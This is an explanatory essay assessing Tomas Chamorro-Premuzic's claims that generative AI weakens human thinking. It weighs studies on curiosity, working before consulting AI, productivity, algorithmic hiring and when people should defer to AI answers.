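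### Earlier alarms about newspapers, television and writing

McKinsey's interviewer asked Chamorro-Premuzic whether humans haven't always blamed technology for their problems. He replied that people once feared newspapers would leave them with no news to exchange and so no reason to meet. But he thinks the critics of television were right, because people read less after it spread.

That reply shows that an alarm can be justified, but reading less doesn't necessarily mean thinking worse. Some of the reading that television replaced may have been light novels, and some of what people watched may have taught them something. To support his larger claim, he would need evidence that television weakened people's judgment.

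The oldest example is writing. New Scientist notes that Socrates distrusted it, a fear that seems misplaced some 2,400 years later, and adds that today's critics, unlike Socrates, have data. Socrates may have been partly right, since people who write things down probably memorize less, but most of us think having libraries is worth that loss.

A history of false alarms is a reason to be cautious about new ones, but it doesn't prove them wrong, because each technology takes over different work. PsyPost makes this point about the writer Nicholas Carr, who argued that search engines were damaging people's ability to think deeply. Someone using a search engine still had to interpret the results and put them in context. A chatbot can do both, which leaves the user with less to practice.

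### If the tool is part of the mind

A broader philosophical objection is to treating unaided thinking as the standard. In *Outsourcing the self*, ln24 draws on the philosopher Andy Clark, who criticizes the "brainbound" view that thinking happens only inside the head. In 1998, Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and consults it whenever he goes out. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and so is part of his mind.

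On this view, we should judge a person and her tools by how well they work together. Testing someone without her chatbot is like taking away Otto's notebook and concluding that he has become forgetful. Chamorro-Premuzic partly agrees, since he thinks a person with a smartphone is more capable than a smart person of the 1960s. But when he says that outsourcing thought changes what it means to be human, he assumes that thinking done with a machine is no longer fully ours.

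The objection works well for skills that people can safely do without. Being slow at long division matters very little if a calculator is always available. The objection works less well for judgment. Otto can reasonably trust his notebook without checking it because he wrote the entries himself. A chatbot's answers come from elsewhere and can be wrong in ways the user has never seen. If she can't recognize a bad answer, she and the chatbot together will also judge badly.

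Some thinking is also worth doing for reasons other than the answer. *Outsourcing thinking* (2026) quotes the writer Andy Masley's list of cases in which people should not outsource their thinking. The list includes thinking that builds knowledge a person will need later but can't easily put into words, and thinking that expresses care for someone else. A chatbot might write an excellent wedding speech, but the couple would probably prefer to know that their friend had thought about them.

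### AI that makes people do the work

Generative AI can guide people through a problem instead of giving them the answer. Tankelevitch told Fortune that there is some evidence that AI improves critical thinking when people lead the process and educators guide it. In the high school mathematics research that Liu and colleagues cite, a version of the AI that guided students through problems did less harm to their later performance than an ordinary chatbot, but it did not eliminate the harm. That doesn't necessarily make it better than practicing without AI.

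Chamorro-Premuzic has never denied that AI can help people learn, but he argues that most people don't use it that way. The 61 percent who mainly asked for answers in Liu and colleagues' second experiment support this claim better than his own examples do. Still, the researchers had made copying effortless and offered no reward for learning. Students may behave differently if they want to pass a course and their teacher has set up the AI to give hints first.

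Liu and colleagues put more responsibility on the companies that build AI. They think asking users to limit themselves will help only slightly, because an assistant that answers everything is a constant temptation. They want developers to judge AI partly by what people can do without it after using it. Chamorro-Premuzic proposes nothing comparable in his account of the lazy brain, although it would fit his argument. If people will always take the easier option, changing that option should work better than shaming them for taking it.

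### Tobacco and the limits of the evidence

Chamorro-Premuzic admits that the effects on the brain are not yet known, though he told Thoman that there is a little evidence about its reward circuits. He also told the World Economic Forum that in 20 years scans might show the effects of a lifetime of screen use. That evidence would be about screens in general, so researchers would still have to separate a chatbot's effects from those of games, messages and television.

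In the meantime, he thinks we should ask whether overreacting or underreacting would be worse, and he wants research and regulation. His comparison with the early defenders of tobacco is a fair warning against treating a lack of evidence as proof of safety. But scientists established the harm from smoking by following smokers and non-smokers for years, and Time notes that comparable long-term data on AI do not exist. AI companies also release new systems faster than researchers can study the old ones, so a ten-year study may describe a chatbot that people no longer use.

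## Independent judgment: his advice, and when to trust an algorithm

Nobody has to wait for a ten-year study to decide how to use a chatbot tomorrow. Chamorro-Premuzic gave Thoman most of his practical advice in 2024, with a reason for each part:

- Ask better questions, because AI can already supply answers.
- Keep deep expertise in one or two areas, because you need it to notice when AI makes things up.
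- Check what a chatbot knows about your subject, because you have to offer clients and colleagues something better.
- Make room for serendipity and spend more time away from recommendations, because you will feel freer.
- Spend the time AI saves on learning or creative work, because people who don't are easier to replace.

In their 2023 Harvard Business Review article, Chamorro-Premuzic and Akhtar gave similar advice to people starting their careers. They named three abilities that AI was unlikely to replace: curiosity, humility and emotional intelligence. Curious people hand their dull tasks to AI and break their routines, for example by taking a different route on a daily walk. Humility matters because feeds full of agreeable ideas make people overconfident, so the article recommends asking close colleagues what to start, stop and keep doing. Emotional intelligence matters because AI will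 leave people with less solitary work and more coordination. The article says people should ask, before giving an opinion, whether it serves the team or only themselves.

The article also recommends taking a scientific personality assessment, a product that his company Deeper Signals sells.

Some of his advice conflicts. In *5 Ways to Develop Talent for an Unpredictable Future*, he tells employers that people outside the top 1 percent of a field are better off as "a jack of all trades", and advises employers to give less weight to technical expertise when choosing leaders. A worker could combine wide interests with one deep specialty, but an employer who followed this advice might not reward the specialty. He also writes that two-thirds of attempts to improve people through feedback don't produce the desired results, so asking a colleague three questions may not achieve much.

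The chapters of *I, Human* end with self-assessment questionnaires, and in the last chapter Chamorro-Premuzic encourages readers to slow down and leave room for spontaneity. An academic reviewer recommended the book but had hoped for more studies and action plans. The complaint is fair, because a reader can learn from a questionnaire that she is impatient without getting any help to change.

### Can people make themselves more curious?

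In *Build Your Curiosity Muscle*, Chamorro-Premuzic defines curiosity as the motivation to learn, be open to new ideas and explore new environments. Psychologists often measure two parts of curiosity separately. Epistemic curiosity is the desire for knowledge and is close to what he calls learnability. Perceptual curiosity is an interest in new sights, sounds and places.

In *A meta-analytic investigation of the impact of curiosity-enhancing interventions*, Schutte and Malouff (2022) combined 41 randomized trials with 4,496 participants. The interventions raised curiosity by 0.57 standard deviations, or 0.49 after a correction for bias from small studies. At the corrected figure, the average person in the trained group would be more curious than about 69 percent of the untrained group.

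But 35 of the 41 interventions lasted a day or less, and only two tried to raise curiosity in general. In one experiment, researchers showed people photographs of major cities and asked them to guess each city. Guessing can make someone want the answer without making them more curious a month later. Researchers don't know how long the effects last.

In *Smartphone-based program for enhancing curiosity and its associated virtues*, Gross and Schooler (2025) tested something closer to his advice. For three weeks, an app asked people to pursue goals they had set themselves, such as listening to a new podcast at lunch, and to complete small challenges, such as changing a routine. The researchers compared the app users with people on a waiting list. Of the 110 people who enrolled, 91 finished.

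App users gained more perceptual curiosity than people on the waiting list, but about half of the difference came from a drop in the waiting list's scores. The gains in epistemic curiosity were not statistically significant. The participants had volunteered because they wanted to become more curious, and they rated themselves. A different route to work may therefore make people more interested in their surroundings, but the study provides little evidence that it makes them keener to understand things.

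Research from Columbia University complicates his claim that quick answers weaken curiosity. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Satisfying Our Curiosity Makes Us More Curious, Not Less* (2026), Daphna Shohamy and Yaniv Abir describe a study of 5,831 volunteers who saw trivia questions and chose whether to wait for each answer. After a satisfying answer, people were willing to wait longer for answers to related questions. The volunteers did not use AI, and they had to wait if they wanted an answer, whereas a chatbot answers almost at once.

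Schutte and Malouff suggest that a mystery works best when people can't immediately get the information. This is compatible with the Columbia result, since a person can be curious before getting an answer and then curious about something else afterwards. Guessing before asking a chatbot might encourage both kinds of curiosity, though neither group of researchers tested this.

### Answering before asking AI

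Guessing first might also help people check AI's answers, because it gives them something to compare with. *Thinking Twice* (2026) tested this with 130 people solving brain teasers. Those who had to try alone before using ChatGPT did better than those who had it from the start or had no help. They also sent it more prompts, and their final answers were better than their first ones. However, a brain teaser usually has one answer that is easy to recognize as correct, which is rarely true of a decision at work.

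Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) used a more realistic task in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. They gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to read documents of varying reliability and write an essay defending a decision about a civic problem. They randomly assigned participants to have a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it, or none of it.

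With 30 minutes, people who started without AI wrote better essays, and those who had AI from the start remembered less of the documents. With only 10 minutes, early access to AI improved the essays instead. The extra 20 minutes greatly improved the work of people who started without AI but did little for those who started with it. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking were similar across the groups, so people may not notice which way of working is better for them.

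"Think first" is therefore good advice for someone who has time to think, but a person with a daily sales quota might do worse by following it.

Making people commit to an answer doesn't always work either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes research in which this reduced automatic acceptance of AI's advice more reliably than explanations did. But it also cites a 373-participant study on the risk of violence in psychiatry, where three such methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy thinking hard, the group Chamorro-Premuzic worries about most.

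Sometimes the best first answer is "I don't know". In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to withhold an answer, even though the advice was usually wrong. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, people asked AI less often and answered more accurately, but they only partly regained that willingness. This makes the advice about humility more practical than it is in the Harvard Business Review article. Someone who has written down "I don't know" has a reason to ask what the chatbot's confident answer is based on.

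### Where did the saved time go?

Chamorro-Premuzic blames social media for stagnant productivity after 2008, but most economists explain it differently. Economists measure labor productivity as output per hour worked.

In 2014 the economist John Fernald dated the slowdown in US productivity growth to about 2004, before the financial crisis and two years before Facebook opened to the general public. Fernald found the slowdown mainly in industries that produced information technology or used it heavily, and argued that an unusual burst of gains from computers and the internet had ended. Robert Gordon, another economist, thinks recent inventions have done less for productivity than electricity or the combustion engine did.

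A third explanation is that companies need years of training and reorganization before a new technology pays off. Chamorro-Premuzic himself uses a version of this in his article on developing talent, where he cites Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate that every dollar spent on technology requires nine more for people and the way they work. If that is right, employers who buy software and skip the training are a more likely cause than employees who look at TikTok.

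Social media could still reduce output when people use it during paid hours, but scrolling in the evening doesn't directly reduce output per hour, because people aren't working then. The advice to spend saved time on learning may still be sound, but the productivity figures don't support it.

### Why he trusts algorithms in hiring

Chamorro-Premuzic dislikes letting software choose people's films, but he has long wanted employers to rely more on data when hiring. In *Will AI Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring?* (2020), he criticized them for trusting intuition. He and the industry analyst Josh Bersin have also argued that AI tools can greatly reduce bias by screening for traits that affect performance, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Artificial Intelligence Brings Out the Worst and the Best in Us*.

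The evidence for this view predates modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical rules and found that the rules usually did at least as well. In 2000 Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies of health and behavior. The rules were about 10 percent more accurate on average, and experts did substantially better in only a small minority of studies. In 2013 Kuncel and colleagues looked at hiring and university admissions. They found that using a formula instead of an expert's judgment to combine information about applicants improved the prediction of job performance by more than 50 percent.

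The formula can be as simple as adding a test score to two interview ratings. Its main advantage is that it gives the same fact the same weight every time. An interviewer may judge differently when tired, or may favor an applicant who shares a hobby such as rowing.

Meehl also described when to overrule a formula. Suppose it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, but you have just learned that he broke his leg. You would be right to ignore the formula, because you know a decisive fact that it leaves out. Experts go wrong when they treat too many cases as exceptions of this kind.

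Newer software can also score what applicants write. Dolan (2026), in *Can an algorithm judge a future leader?*, describes a system that Pieter Bronkhorst and Jurgen Becker trained on the answers of 15,411 applicants for leadership jobs. Bronkhorst works for a company that sells assessments. The system's scores for 1,168 other applicants had a correlation of 0.63 with those of three experienced assessors, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is substantial, but agreement with human assessors doesn't show who will lead well. If the assessors overrate confident writers, software that learns from human judgments may do the same.

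In passages from his January 2026 column that appear in Briefly's *The surprising ways AI could reduce bias at work*, Chamorro-Premuzic acknowledges that tools trained on past hiring and promotions reproduce the demographic preferences of the people who made those decisions. Berg and Chamorro-Premuzic want employers to test for such bias, but they argue that AI only has to be better than current methods, not perfect. That standard is sensible for one employer but less reassuring if hundreds buy the same software, because an applicant whom it underrates could then lose her chance with all of them.

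### A hiring decision, taken apart

Suppose a company has 100 applicants for 20 jobs answering customers' calls. Before anyone can predict who will do well, the managers have to decide what doing well means. They could want short calls, solved problems or employees who stay for at least two years, and each goal would favor different applicants. If they ask software to find people like those the company promoted in the past, they are also choosing a goal, possibly a bad one, and more accurate predictions won't correct it.

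Suppose they choose solved problems. A manager who reads the files and follows her instincts picks 20 people, and 11 turn out well. A formula using the same test scores and interview ratings picks 20, and 13 turn out well. If that difference holds over many rounds of hiring, she should use the formula to predict who will do well. She can still make an exception if a fire alarm interrupted an applicant's test.

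Now suppose half the applicants are women, and the formula picks 15 men and five women. Someone has to find out why, decide whether to use the list, and explain the decision to people who didn't get a job. The manager can't answer them by saying the computer chose, because she or her colleagues chose the goal and the formula, and decided to follow it.

She shows good judgment in deferring to the formula because she has evidence that it is accurate and can defend its purpose. This largely reconciles Chamorro-Premuzic's two positions, because a viewer who watches whatever Netflix lists first may never have asked what they want from the evening, and so may have let the software choose the goal as well.

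### When AI is better than the person checking it

Chamorro-Premuzic told Thoman that generative AI gives people a mass-produced consensus and "rarely gives you the most brilliant answer". Experts could therefore prove their value by beating it. That advice was more realistic in 2024 than it is now.

The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Averaging existing beliefs would not have settled a question open for 80 years. AFP reported in October 2026 that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. Few professionals can expect to prove their value by outperforming such systems at the tasks the systems do best.

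Checking them is also harder than it sounds. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, most of which predate today's leading models. People working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person helped when the person was the stronger partner and did harm when the AI was. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a review designed to update itself as new experiments appear, also finds that the combination does better than people alone but worse than the better of the two.

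Simple arithmetic shows how a checker can do harm. Suppose AI gets a share e of its answers wrong, and she catches and corrects a share d of those errors. She also changes a share f of its correct answers to wrong ones. Checking improves the results only if e × d is greater than (1 − e) × f. If she catches half the errors, her limits are:

| AI's error rate (e) | Correct answers she can spoil (f) before checking does harm |
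|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 1% | 0.5% |

As AI improves, people who check its work have to become much more careful about overruling it. Deep expertise is still worth keeping where checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, nine outside mathematicians verified the Erdős result, although none of them had found it. A forecast about next year's election has no proof to check, so the best guide is usually the forecaster's record on many earlier questions. Experts who want to remain useful checkers should also keep doing some of the work themselves, since Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) think offloading to AI may erode particular skills, even if basic mental abilities are more resilient.

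Asking good questions remains valuable when it means choosing what to aim for. Chamorro-Premuzic also meant it as career advice, and told Thoman that a smart prompt engineer, someone skilled at instructing AI, had better prospects than a machine learning scientist. That advice is riskier, because instructing AI takes less skill as systems get better at interpreting what people want.

People can follow his advice about curiosity and serendipity without outperforming AI. They still enjoy learning chess decades after computers overtook the world champion. But learning a new task protects less against losing a job if AI can soon do it too, and employees can't know in advance which skills employers will still pay for.

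Chamorro-Premuzic and Akhtar expected emotional intelligence to remain uniquely human "even if AI learns to fake empathy and consideration". A patient may well want a nurse who really cares about her, however good the imitation, but an employer who only measures customer satisfaction may not pay extra for real empathy.

Humility matters more now than it did in their article, where it mostly meant knowing your weaknesses and listening to colleagues. It now also means accepting a machine's answer over your own when the machine has a better record, which is hard for someone who thinks she has to prove her value by beating it.
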